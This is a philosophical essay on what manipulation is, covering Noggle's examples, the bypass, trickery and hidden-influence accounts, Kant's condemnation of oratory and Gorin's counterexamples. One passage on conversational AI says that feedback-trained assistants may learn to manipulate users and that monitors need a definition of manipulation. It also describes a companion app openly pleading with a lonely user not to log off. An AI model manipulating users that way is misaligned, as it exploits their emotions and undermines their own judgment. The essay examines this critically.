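# Manipulation and rational agency: competing philosophical accounts, tested on persuasive AI

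## What are philosophers asking when they ask what manipulation is?

Manipulation is a way of getting people to think, feel or act as someone else wishes. Philosophers usually place it between rational persuasion, which offers people reasons, evidence or arguments they can assess for themselves, and coercion, which forces or threatens them. They disagree about which influences between the two count as manipulation, and about whether there is always something wrong with manipulation. For a long time the topic came up mainly in medical ethics, because a patient's consent seems worthless if a doctor manipulated her into giving it. Advertising, political campaigning and online platforms have since made it a subject of its own.

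Robert Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with an example. Tonya plans to do Y, and Irving wants her to do X instead. Reasoning with her has not worked, and he is unwilling to use force. Suppose Y is taking a job abroad and X is staying put. Irving might exaggerate the job's drawbacks. He might make Tonya feel guilty for wanting to go (a guilt trip), convince her that her friends will scorn her for it (peer pressure), or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (gaslighting). Or he might make it clear that if she goes, he will sulk and withdraw his friendship (emotional blackmail).

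Noggle lists ten tactics and claims only that people could reasonably call each of them manipulation. Whether a tactic counts can depend on the details. For example, perhaps Irving would not be manipulating Tonya by making her feel guilty about something seriously immoral. The tactics also have surprisingly little in common. Gaslighting fails if Tonya sees what Irving is doing, but emotional blackmail, such as a threat to sulk, works only if she notices the threat.

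### Ordinary and global manipulation

In debates about free will, philosophers also use "manipulation" to mean something much more drastic. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys the standard cases. In one, from Alfred Mele, Sweet Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of Chuck, a man who enjoys killing. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, reflects, finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly, plans the murder and carries it out. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his murders but Sally is not responsible for hers.

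Philosophers use cases like these in an argument about determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. The argument is that a manipulated person is not responsible for what she does, and that no relevant difference separates her from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, so nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything. Whether this argument works is a large and separate question.

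Noggle calls the treatment of Sally global manipulation, the kind that reprograms all or most of a mind, typically by extraordinary means such as neurological engineering, supernatural intervention or brainwashing. Irving's tactics are ordinary manipulation. A guilt trip leaves Tonya's memory, character and nearly all her beliefs unchanged. A few cases don't fit neatly into either category. Derk Pereboom's Professor Plum decides to commit a murder because neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning egoistic just before he deliberates. They interfere with only one decision, but their method is not an everyday tactic.

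Ordinary manipulation might do on a small scale what global manipulation does on a large one, leaving Tonya slightly less free or less responsible. Noggle says that few people have explored this connection. But even if Tonya is fully responsible for turning down the job, we can still ask how Irving got her to do it.

### Two questions

When philosophers ask what manipulation is, they are asking two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and what makes them so. The evaluation question is whether, when and why manipulation is wrong. Philosophers tend to discuss the two together. *Manipulation* (Harrison, 2015), a review of an essay collection with the same title, lists several questions that the contributors raise, including whether manipulation necessarily involves wrongdoing, whether it always involves deception and whether it must be intentional. Of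 these three, only the first is an evaluation question.

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way that one might define murder as wrongful homicide, although doing so would answer both questions at once. Allen Wood objected that such definitions are of little use in moral argument, and Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, give a modern example. Suppose someone asks what is wrong with social media and is told that it can be manipulative. That reply is informative, but if "manipulative" already meant "wrongly influential", it would only repeat the complaint. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), also defines the term before making moral judgments, because he thinks a manipulative act may be good. For example, a doctor might manipulate a patient to get her away from a serious health risk.

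The questions are distinct, but an answer to one can constrain the answer to the other. Noggle shows this with two answers that each look harmless alone. If manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is absolutely wrong, then no influence except rational persuasion is ever legitimate. Wearing a good suit to a job interview would then be a moral offence, since one day's clothes are hardly evidence of what the wearer is like the rest of the year. Avoiding this conclusion requires rejecting either the definition or the claim that manipulation is absolutely wrong.

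### Persuasion, agency, autonomy and wrongness

Irving first tried rational persuasion. He might have told Tonya that the contract abroad runs for only a year and that rent there would take half her salary. She could check both claims, and she could also accept them and decide that she did not care. This counts as rational persuasion even if Irving badly wanted her to stay, so long as he offered her something she could weigh.

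When she weighs it, she exercises rational agency, the capacity to form beliefs, set goals and act on the basis of reasons. Someone exercises this capacity when she puts a pan down because a guest has told her that the handle is loose, but not when she drops a hot pan because it burns her fingers, even though she has good reason to drop it.

Personal autonomy is a wider notion: running one's life by values and decisions that are one's own. In another of Noggle's stories, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may well be getting around her reasoning, but he is also protecting a decision that is more truly hers than the temptation is. Philosophers therefore dispute how closely manipulation is tied to lost autonomy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, argue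 that manipulation undermines autonomy because it covertly subverts a person's power to decide. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to a later article by the same three, argues instead that a person may remain fully autonomous while being manipulated, and that empirical testing is needed to find out whether a given technology reduces its users' autonomy.

Even readers who approve of what Irving did for Tonya may feel that another way would have been better. Philosophers call an act pro tanto wrong if it is wrong to some extent, though other considerations may outweigh the wrong. If I break a promise to meet a friend because I am driving an injured stranger to hospital, I do the right thing, but there is still something wrong with breaking the promise. In Noggle's example, Tonya is instead a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is the interrogator who manipulates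 her into revealing its location. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, Irving acts rightly on balance, but it would have been better to learn the location without manipulating her, if he could.

A rival view holds that manipulation is only prima facie wrong, meaning that there is a presumption against it that lapses in some situations. On that view, Irving has nothing to regret. Marcia Baron has defended a combination of the two views that seems to me the most natural reading of ordinary judgment. On her account, a player who misdirects an opponent in a game does nothing wrong, but in most of life there is a moral reason against manipulation that other considerations can outweigh.

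### Four accounts and four tests

Most answers to the identification question fall into a few families. On the bypass account, manipulation influences people by going around or subverting their capacity to reason. On Noggle's 1996 trickery account, manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them, for example by inducing a false belief or an unwarranted fear. Moti Gorin defends a reason-tracking account, on which manipulation is influence whose method is not guided by the target's reasons. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold the hidden-influence account, on which manipulation is influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

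Another account, the pressure account, treats manipulation as pressure on a choice that falls short of coercion, but most of its defenders say it describes only some manipulation. A minority of philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case.

Philosophers mostly choose among these by what Jongepier and Klenk call the method of cases. They propose a set of conditions, then check whether it sorts real and imagined examples correctly. Jongepier and Klenk point out that these judgments rest on intuition, and that the intuitions in the literature may be those of a rather narrow set of Western, educated and wealthy people. That is a reason to rely on the plainest cases, and to ask more of a definition than agreement with cases. Four tests of a definition seem fair.

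An account of manipulation should fit the clear cases, and Irving's tactics are good examples. It need not fit them all, and Noggle allows that a well-supported theory might lead us to revise our judgment of some. But a theory that excludes guilt trips or gaslighting altogether fails as an account of manipulation.

An account of manipulation should also not count ordinary emotional appeals and good advice as manipulative. "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" appeals to feelings more than it conveys facts, but it is hard to believe that everyone who asks it is a manipulator. The same goes for a friend whose voice shakes when she tells Tonya that the new employer has a record of not paying its staff. Some common examples are less clear. Noggle treats graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking as not obviously manipulative, while Sunstein includes frightening pictures on cigarette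 packets among eight cases about which he asks which are manipulative, and why. I would not count either verdict on the pictures against an account. It is difficult to pass both this test and the previous one, because an account broadened to include the guilt trip will often include the worried friend's warning too.

A good account should help explain what is bad about manipulation when it is bad. Harm to the target does not fully explain it, since people also object to manipulation that benefits its target. People object in this way to nudges, which steer a choice by changing how options are presented, without removing options or adding much cost. A cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level can face this objection even if its diners benefit. The words "when it is bad" leave room for views like Cohen's. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, a paper accepted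 but not yet published, he denies that manipulation is even pro tanto wrong, because he finds no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, that every case shares. An account that explains the bad cases without condemning the innocent ones could satisfy both him and his opponents.

People also have to be able to apply an account of manipulation. Irving should be able to ask himself, before he speaks, whether he is about to manipulate Tonya, and an onlooker should have some way to tell afterwards. The boundary need not be sharp. Jongepier and Klenk borrow Sophie Grace Chappell's comparison with mountains, which shade off into hills but which geologists still study. But the requirement does rule out inferring manipulation from the foolishness of the choice. Sarah Skwire accused the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller of roughly that when they called various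 sales practices manipulative. In her view, they were showing contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. If Tonya stays home and it turns out badly, that alone is not evidence that Irving manipulated her.

Conversational AI has made this last test pressing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that hundreds of millions of people now encounter AI-generated content every day through chat assistants, customer service bots and companion apps, and that in laboratory studies such systems are often at least as persuasive as non-experts. Training a system on its users' feedback may reward it for manipulating them, even if nobody planned this. A company that wants to prevent this must train the system differently or monitor its output, and either approach requires a definition of manipulation. A definition that is too broad will interfere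 with tutoring and comfort, and one that is too narrow will miss cases of manipulation. According to Bengio and colleagues, experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, though researchers dispute where the line lies. This definition is close to the hidden-influence account, and a monitor built on it might well allow a companion app to tell a lonely user openly that it will be heartbroken if she logs off.

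## Why did Kant condemn rhetoric, and what do Kantians say is wrong with manipulation?

Listeners in a parliament or a church usually know that the speaker wants to win them over, just as a lonely user can see why a companion app openly pleads with them not to log off. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the German philosopher whose ethics underlie much of the moral criticism of manipulation, thought that such a speaker could still wrong his listeners. He explains why in section 53 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790; translated by Paul Guyer and Eric Matthews, 2000).

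### The poet and the orator

In this section, Kant ranks poetry first among the arts and contrasts it with oratory to show what is good about it. Poets play with illusion but deceive nobody, because a poem is openly a piece of play. The orator uses the poet's methods on matters that his listeners have to decide in earnest, such as a legal verdict or a question of duty. Kant describes this art as "deceiving by means of beautiful illusion". He says the orator wins people's minds for his own advantage "before they can judge", and so robs them of their freedom.

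In a footnote, Kant says that beautiful poems have always given him pure enjoyment, while even the best speeches, ancient or modern, leave him with a feeling of disapproval. Orators, he says, know how to move people "like machines" to a judgment on important matters that must lose all its weight once those people reflect calmly. He thinks the orator's art deserves no respect at all because it uses human weakness for the speaker's purposes.

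Kant thought that good purposes do not excuse rhetoric. Suppose a preacher terrifies his congregation into giving money to a hospital that needs it. Kant would object that the preacher has corrupted the givers' motives, since they did the right thing out of fear, not because it was right. He adds that the same techniques can hide vice and error, so an audience that knows about them never quite stops suspecting a trick.

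Kant does allow a kind of eloquence. He thinks a clear grasp of the subject, lively examples and well-chosen language influence people enough without any "machinery of persuasion". His ideal speaker also has a fruitful imagination and a lively sympathy for what is truly good. So Kant accepts warm speech as long as it leaves listeners to judge for themselves, and objects to speech that sways them before they can judge.

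Kant's remark about calm reflection suggests a practical test: wait, and see whether the listener still agrees. The preacher's congregation might well want their money back a few days later. But the test can go wrong in both directions. A woman whose partner has convinced her that her memory is failing may reflect calmly for years and still believe him, because he has damaged the capacity she would need to detect the manipulation. And a man who accepts a sound argument for giving up drink may calmly talk himself out of it a week later. A change of mind on reflection is therefore some evidence of manipulation, but it can't be what makes something manipulation.

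Kant's use of "persuasion" can mislead, because he usually means something bad by it. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he distinguishes conviction, which rests on grounds that hold for anyone with reason, from persuasion, which rests only on the believer's particular make-up. He recommends testing one's grounds on other people to tell the two apart. What philosophers of manipulation call rational persuasion is closer to Kant's conviction.

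### Does Kant reject all rhetoric?

In the English translation, Kant condemns "rhetoric" in the main text but counts "rhetoric" among the beautiful arts in the footnote. The German uses different words for what he condemns and what he approves. He condemns *Beredsamkeit*, insofar as it means the art of persuading, and *Rednerkunst*, the orator's art. He approves of *Rhetorik*, by which he means skill in talking combined with speaking well. As Serck-Hanssen points out in *Kant, rhetoric, and paideia*, Guyer and Matthews translate the German word for speaking well in two different ways, so a reader easily loses track of these distinctions.

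Scholars disagree about how much of rhetoric Kant rejected. Leeten's *Kant and the Problem of "True Eloquence"* (2019) lists Robert Dostal, Bryan Garsten and Don Abbott among the commentators who assume that Kant felt only contempt for rhetoric. Serck-Hanssen instead groups Garsten with Scott Stroud and Gina Ercolini, who think that Kant had nothing against rhetoric as such. Both cite overlapping pages of the same book by Garsten, so neither citation is a reliable guide to his view. Stroud's position is clearer. He draws from Kant an "educative rhetoric" that moves people towards better moral states without coercing or manipulating them.

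Leeten thinks this gives rhetoric a larger place in Kant's thought than Kant would have wanted. He argues that Kant was attacking the school rhetoric of his own youth, especially that of Johann Christoph Gottsched, whose handbook went through five editions between 1736 and 1759. One of Gottsched's followers became a professor of rhetoric at Kant's own university in Königsberg. Gottsched also condemned "false eloquence", which relies on illusory reasons. His remedy was to start from reasons that withstand logical criticism, speak naturally and have good intentions. Kant seems to be rejecting this remedy when he dismisses the orator's art "however well intentioned or even really good" its purposes may be. Leeten also notes that Gottsched and Kant both misattribute to Cicero Cato's saying about the good man skilled in speaking.

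On Leeten's reading, Kant objects to any method for producing attitudes in other people. Anyone who follows such a method takes an instrumental stance towards his listeners, even if good intentions limit what he does with it. Kant's good speaker speaks well because he has cultivated his mind and character, not because he has learned a technique.

The shared mistake about Cicero is weak evidence, since it shows at most that Kant took the phrase from Gottsched or from someone who copied him. The remark about good intentions is much stronger evidence, because it is incompatible with the idea that Kant objected only to malicious speakers. But it does not show that he objected to every technique. The footnote condemns the art of using people's weaknesses, and a speaker can study how to make a difficult point clear without doing that.

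Serck-Hanssen defends a more generous reading, on which some rhetoric has a positive moral role. She starts from Kant's distinction between illusion and error. The moon looks larger near the horizon, even to people who know that its size has not changed. This is an illusion, but people make an error only if they believe it. Likewise, a vivid story about someone struggling with his conscience can seem real to an audience without misleading them. The manipulative orator wants his listeners to take his picture for the facts and see no need to think further, while Kant's good speaker uses a vivid picture to start them thinking.

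Part of her case rests on a disputed phrase, in which she reads Kant as claiming that the speaker's heart takes part in the good *through* his imagination. Kant's preposition, *bei*, more naturally means "along with", and seems to mean that a few words earlier in the same sentence. Her distinction between illusion and error does not depend on this reading, and it is helpful because it places the fault in what the speaker wants the audience to do with the picture.

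A theory of manipulation would be far too broad if it held that every studied technique wrongs the listener. It would put a doctor who uses what she learned in a course on breaking bad news in the same class as Irving. Kant's narrower complaint is that the orator exploits weakness to get past people's judgment. That complaint does not apply to the doctor, but it still covers the well-meaning preacher.

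### Humanity as an end and the duty of respect

Section 53 contains very little argument for why it is wrong to treat listeners this way, so we have to turn to Kant's ethics. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always also as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" he means roughly what philosophers now call rational agency, in particular the capacity to set oneself ends. We often use each other as means without doing wrong, as when someone buys bread from a baker, but it is wrong to use a person *merely* as a means.

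Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing he will not. Kant writes that the lender cannot possibly agree to what the borrower is doing to him. If the lender knew about it, he would not lend the money.

Some of Irving's tactics fit this example well. Exaggerating the drawbacks of the job works only if Tonya does not know he is exaggerating. The guilt trip fits less well, because she may see what he is doing and stay home anyway. A Kantian has to read "cannot agree" more broadly to cover it. Perhaps the point is that Irving does not seek her agreement at all, since his pressure works whether or not she thinks he is right.

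Kant returns to the subject in the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he separates duties of love from duties of respect. He lists arrogance, defamation and ridicule as violations of respect, but not manipulation. The closest he comes is a passage on how to treat other people's mistakes. Kant says we should not dismiss a person's error as absurd, but should assume there is some truth in his judgment, look for it, and help him see what misled him, so that he keeps his respect for his own understanding. Gaslighting does almost the reverse, since the gaslighter wants Tonya to stop respecting her own understanding and rely on his.

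The American philosopher Thomas Hill drew a general principle from Kant's discussion of respect. He wrote that one should try to reason with others rather than manipulate them by nonrational techniques (1980, quoted by Noggle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The principle can explain why people object even to manipulation that benefits them. Because Hill says "try", it may also leave room for an interrogator to manipulate a captured terrorist after trying and failing to reason with them. Kant's own view of lying leaves very little room for this, because he thought lying was always wrong.

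Hill answers the evaluation question but leaves much of the identification question open, because his principle does not identify which techniques are manipulative. Smiling at someone and lowering one's voice in a sickroom are both nonrational techniques, but neither seems manipulative.

### Disrespect without bypassing

In *Evaluating Manipulation*, a chapter of his book on the subject, Cass Sunstein (2025) summarises the Kantian view that manipulation is wrong for much the same reasons as lying and paternalistic coercion: it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. Irving could insult Tonya even if his tactic fails, because the insult lies in how he treats her, whereas the loss of agency is something that happens in her when the tactic works.

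The Kantian claim that manipulation bypasses reason is psychological, so evidence about how guilt trips and flattery work could refute it. The claim that manipulation fails to respect rational agency is a moral one about the relation between two people. Kant does not separate the two claims when he talks of machines in section 53, which may be why people often assume they go together.

In Kant's example of the false promise, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. The lender considers the sum, the repayment date and what he knows of the borrower, and draws a sensible conclusion. The borrower doesn't bypass the lender's reasoning but counts on him to reason well, yet this is one of Kant's central examples of using a person merely as a means. Anyone who accepts the example should also accept that a manipulator can disrespect someone's rational agency while relying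 on it.

Several recent philosophers take this approach. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and picks them for their effect, so a bad reason may serve him as well as a good one. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit their targets' capacity to respond to reasons and turn it against them. Moti Gorin argues that influence can be manipulative without bypassing or subverting the target's rationality.

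An influence can also bypass someone's reason without insulting them. A nurse who hums to calm a delirious patient does this. In section 53, Kant complains that music carries into the neighbourhood and imposes itself on people who never asked for it. He compares it to a perfumed handkerchief, which forces everyone nearby to enjoy the scent if they wish to breathe. This kind of imposition has little to do with the listeners' reason, yet Kant treats it as a matter of manners, calling it a lack of urbanity, and reserves his contempt for the orator.

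A Kantian who makes only the claim about respect is therefore less vulnerable to objections from psychology. But she has to explain what disrespect is without appealing to the idea of "bypassing reason", and help people apply that explanation. Irving and a sincere friend might say the same words to Tonya, and if the difference lies in the stance each takes towards her, an onlooker may struggle to tell which is manipulating her.

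### Can anyone damage a free will?

Kant had his own reason to be wary of the bypass claim. He held that desires move a rational agent only if she lets them, a doctrine the Kant scholar Henry Allison named the incorporation thesis. If that is right, an orator can tempt or confuse his listeners but can't literally turn them into machines.

Reshenin's (2017) master's thesis, *Kant on Manipulation and Personal Autonomy*, tries to account for manipulation with Kant's idea that we can view human action from two standpoints. Seen as part of nature, everything we do has causes, and a manipulator can learn and exploit some of them. As rational agents, we must regard ourselves as free. Reshenin concludes that a person who lacks the courage to think for herself is partly responsible for being easy to manipulate, though he insists that this does nothing to justify the manipulator. Even so, this conclusion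 seems too harsh on victims of gaslighting, who may have had plenty of courage at the start.

The two standpoints explain how manipulation can work, but they make it harder to see what manipulation damages. Werner (2022), in *Manipulation and the Value of Rational Agency*, argues that Kant's original framework makes both the value and the vulnerability of rational agency hard to understand. In that framework, transcendental idealism, space, time and natural causes belong to the world as it appears to us and not to things as they are in themselves. If our free agency does not belong to the world of natural causes, it is unclear how an advertisement could injure it.

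Werner thinks that a suitably revised Kantian view is still promising, and he sets Robert Noggle's doubts about Kantian accounts against Kant's own remarks on moral illusion. Kant's best-known discussion of that topic is in his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), where he observes that civilised people are all actors to some extent, putting on a show of affection, modesty and respect for others. Kant approves, because everyone understands the show and so nobody is deceived, and because people who act out a virtue for long enough may come to acquire it.

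A ban on all nonrational influence would condemn wearing a good suit to a job interview. Someone who accepts Kant's remarks on politeness can reply that both sides know the convention, so the interviewers can discount the suit as much as they like. This reply fails where only one side knows the convention, as when a fraudster wears a doctor's white coat.

Werner also claims that a revised Kantian view would avoid a weakness in Noggle's trickery account, which judges manipulation by the manipulator's own ideals. He develops this point in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024). He concludes that an adequate account of autonomy needs several dimensions, because autonomy has different facets that may have different kinds of value. That seems right about Tonya. After a guilt trip she can still reason and still holds her own values, but Irving has had too much say in what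 she is thinking about. A model that scores an influence on several scales will explain more than a single yes-or-no test, but people will find it harder to use in the middle of a conversation.

### Is Kant's rational agent too intellectual?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle raises an objection that applies to both Hill and Werner if they stay close to Kant. Kant's rational agent seems to be purely intellectual. If we respect people only by treating them as such agents, then unemotional argument may be the only acceptable way to influence anyone. Asking "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" would be an insult, because it appeals to emotion.

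Section 53 gives some support for this. Kant thinks that when people's legal rights or moral duties are at stake, even a trace of exuberant wit and imagination is unworthy of the business, a standard that would rule out most good sermons. But in the same passage he recommends lively examples, and in the footnote he requires the good speaker to feel something.

Elsewhere Kant gives feeling a large role in morality. Respect, for him, is a feeling that reason produces. In the *Doctrine of Virtue* he writes that a person without any moral feeling would be morally dead, and that we have a duty to cultivate the feeling we have. He also tells us not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because the compassion we feel there may get us to do what the thought of duty alone would not. This advice shows that he did not think feeling always corrupts judgment, although it concerns educating our own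 feelings and does not imply that other people may influence them as they please.

Kant's psychology supports the same conclusion. On Patrick Frierson's reconstruction, which Reshenin follows, a thought or perception leads to action through feeling and desire, as when the smell of a ripe mango gives someone pleasure and makes her want to eat it. If so, a speaker who aroused no feelings would never move anyone to act, and Kant can hardly have required that.

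Kant's demand about motives does cause trouble. He faults the orator because listeners ought to do what is right solely because it is right. As a general rule for influencing people, this would be absurd. Someone who encourages a friend to give blood by mentioning that it takes ten minutes and comes with free biscuits gives him mixed motives but does not manipulate him. Kantians can drop this demand and still object that the orator wins people over before they can judge for themselves.

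They then need a way to tell which feelings come before judgment, and Kant offers one in the *Doctrine of Virtue*. He uses "affect" for a feeling, such as sudden anger, that comes before reflection and makes it impossible or more difficult. Suppose a friend warns Tonya, in a shaking voice, that her new employer often fails to pay its staff. Tonya is frightened, but she can call a former employee in the morning and find out whether she should be. Now suppose Irving gives her the same true information at midnight, in the same voice, and insists on an answer before she goes to bed. He is relying on her fear to determine her answer before she can check anything.

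Slower influence is harder to classify this way. Kant distinguishes affects from passions, which are desires that have become lasting inclinations, and he notes that a person with a passion can be calm and may even base principles on it. If someone feeds Tonya's resentment of her colleagues for a year, she has plenty of time to reflect, but by the end of the year the resentment will be shaping what she notices about them and which of their excuses she believes.

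## Does manipulation bypass the target's reason?

After someone has spent a year feeding her resentment of her colleagues, Tonya still reasons about them. She remembers what they did, weighs their excuses and draws conclusions. It sounds odd to say that this person bypassed her reason, yet many philosophers describe manipulation this way. Moti Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the dominant view and lists seven works that hold some form of it, including Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook. He argues that the view is false.

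### The case for the bypass account

The bypass account clearly distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, because only persuasion works through a person's ability to assess reasons. The account also seems right about certain imaginary cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle supposes that subliminal advertising worked as people commonly imagine, so that a hidden "Drink Coke" message could change what people do without any thought on their part. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly can't do this, but if it could, hardly anyone would hesitate to call it manipulation.

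Gorin suspects that a moral argument also draws people to the account. On this argument, manipulation is wrong and giving people good reasons is not, so nobody can manipulate people by giving them good reasons. The argument is weak because people can use an act that is normally fine to do something wrong. A pickpocket, for example, can ask a stranger for directions to distract them.

Manipulation often bypasses reason, and some people who say it does mean no more than this. Others mean it as a definition, which has to fit all manipulation and nothing else. Whether it fits depends on what "reason" and "bypass" mean.

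Gorin takes reason to be a set of abilities. People can revise their beliefs by the basic rules of logic, judge their options by their own beliefs, values and preferences, adjust all of these when they learn something new, and act on their judgment about what they have most reason to do. The list is useful because someone might interfere with one of these abilities and leave the others intact. A person with a compulsion, for example, may judge well what she ought to do and still fail to do it.

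### If reason plays no part at all

On the strictest reading, a manipulator influences someone without engaging any of these abilities. The clearest examples come from the free will debate. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man called Black who can control the processes in Jones's brain to make Jones choose whatever Black wants. Black never has to step in, because Jones makes the desired choice on his own, but Gorin points out that Black would be manipulating Jones if he stepped in. Alfred Mele imagined Beth, an academic whose dean wishes she worked harder. The dean hires psychologists, who brainwash her into being a highly productive scholar and remove whatever values had been holding her back.

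People like Black are rare, and Eric Cave's account of "motive manipulation" is closer to ordinary life. Cave distinguishes a person's concerns, which are the things she consciously favours, from her unconscious motives. Motive manipulation works by engaging the unconscious motives. In his example, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to the opening of a play with a friend. Halfway there, he triggers her buried compulsion to check the stove, so she turns back and they miss the play, as he intended. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

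He is right not to, because Irving's tactics don't work this way. To give in to Irving's threat to sulk, Tonya has to predict what losing his friendship would be like and compare that with the job. For gaslighting to work, she has to draw a conclusion about her memory from the evidence Irving has supplied. Noggle says in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that none of the ten tactics completely bypasses her capacity to deliberate. The strict reading therefore wrongly implies that none of them is manipulation. It also wrongly counts some other influences as manipulation. A nurse who hums to calm a delirious patient engages none of the abilities on Gorin's list, but she is not manipulating the patient.

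A defender could relax the requirement and say that manipulation bypasses only *conscious* reasoning. This leads to the hidden-influence account, which has its own problems with open tactics like nagging.

Gorin argues against the strict reading with a case he calls Election. A presidential candidate needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he regularly quotes Scripture when he defends his policies in public, although he very much doubts that God exists. Some of these voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. He seems to have manipulated them, but he did not bypass their reasoning, because his plan depended on their drawing that inference.

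Election is also a counterexample to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim, in his essay *Erasmus* (2012), that influence on a person's decision is not manipulative so long as it involves her rationality. Kamphorst and Kalis (2014), in *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*, reply that this is at best incomplete. Many factors affect a rational decision without the person noticing, and someone else can adjust them and so influence which reasons she ends up endorsing. For example, Irving might wait until Tonya has had a miserable phone call about her visa before he truthfully lists the drawbacks of living abroad. She considers every drawback, but he has timed the list so that her mood affects which reasons she endorses.

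Their reply seems correct, but it makes manipulation harder to define. If factors like mood and timing are present in every conversation, they are also present when a considerate friend chooses when to raise a difficult subject. A definition of manipulation has to distinguish the friend's timing from Irving's.

### If any non-rational influence counts

Joseph Raz's definition is much looser. He wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Under this definition, manipulation only has to corrupt the process, even if reason still plays a part, so a guilt trip can easily count.

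The account then depends on what it takes to pervert a decision. The simplest answer, that any non-rational influence on someone's deliberation perverts it, is too broad, as Noggle shows in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On that answer, people who design graphic warnings about smoking are manipulators, which is arguable, but so are applicants who wear suits to interviews and anyone who appeals to the Golden Rule by asking "How would you feel if someone did that to you?"

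Perhaps these people do manipulate, but innocently. We could use "manipulation" as a neutral word, like "influence", and criticize only the bad kind. Noggle objects that we would still need to know what separates the bad kind from the rest, which the definition was supposed to explain.

Another option is to count emotions as part of reason. When Tonya hears that her new employer often fails to pay its staff, worrying is a sensible way to take in the news, and someone who felt nothing would probably be reasoning worse. The appeal to the Golden Rule then looks like rational persuasion too, since imagining how another person feels is a way of finding something out. But guilt can also be a sensible response to the facts, so Irving can defend his guilt trip on the same grounds. We would still need to know which emotional appeals are manipulative. Kant tried to answer that question by distinguishing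 feelings that come before reflection from feelings that leave room for it, but his distinction hardly covers resentment that builds up over a year.

Defenders of the bypass account therefore have trouble defining bypassing. If it means that reason plays no part, Irving's tactics don't count as manipulation, but if it means that anything non-rational plays a part, even appeals to the Golden Rule count as manipulation.

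### Subverting reason

Many defenders of the account broaden it to say that manipulation either bypasses *or subverts* a person's rational capacities. The candidate in Election might engage the voters' reasoning and still subvert it, since he wants them to vote in a way they probably wouldn't if they knew more about him. Gorin tries several definitions of "subvert", each meant to handle the counterexample to the previous one.

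He begins with active interference, putting someone into a psychological state that stops her rational capacities from working properly. In the theatre trip example, the friend has decided to see the play, but her compulsion keeps her from acting on that decision. In Legislation, politicians want a bill passed because it will strengthen their hold on power and enrich their patrons. They frighten the public through a compliant press, then present the bill as a security measure, and it passes with little opposition. The frightened citizens can still think, but they are likely to give safety more weight than it deserves.

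The definition fails in a case called Futile Treatment. Ms. Jackson is ninety, and her doctor, Dr. Rasmussin, judges that she has at most six months to live. She also has a curable condition that is not life-threatening, and she insists on treating it because she thinks nothing that might improve her health or extend her life is futile. The treatment is expensive and scarce, and giving it to her would mean denying it to a younger or healthier patient. Dr. Rasmussin does not intend to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He knows that people often judge the same fact differently depending on how it is put, so he tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 per cent do. She decides that it is too risky and "refuses" it.

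The doctor seems to have manipulated her into agreeing with him and keeping her good opinion of him. He did this by exploiting a flaw already in her reasoning, not by putting her into a state that disabled it. Someone might object that he interfered with her reasoning by frightening her, but a one-in-ten chance of dying deserves some fear. The flaw is that she would have wanted the treatment if he had described the same odds as a nine-in-ten chance of surviving.

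Gorin therefore considers a definition based on the function of rational capacities. Suppose their function is to help a person achieve her own ends, given her beliefs, values and preferences. To subvert them is then to influence her by a process that keeps them from serving that function, no matter who or what caused the underlying flaw. This definition handles Ms. Jackson's case well, because she wants every chance of better health and a longer life, and the doctor's choice of words led her to decide against one of those chances.

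Gorin offers two cases against this definition. In the milder one, a severely depressed patient has considered views about her treatment but can't bring herself to act on them during a bout of depression. Her doctor words the options so that she chooses what those views support. The wording serves her ends by getting her to act on her views when her reasoning can't. Some people will deny that the doctor manipulates her, but Gorin suspects they are assuming that manipulation must be wrong. He thinks the doctor does manipulate her, and that this is not even pro tanto wrong, because she isn't responding to reasons well enough and the doctor is steering her towards something her own views give her good reason to do. His position is consistent, but it gives the doubters little reason to change their minds, so the case is not very strong evidence.

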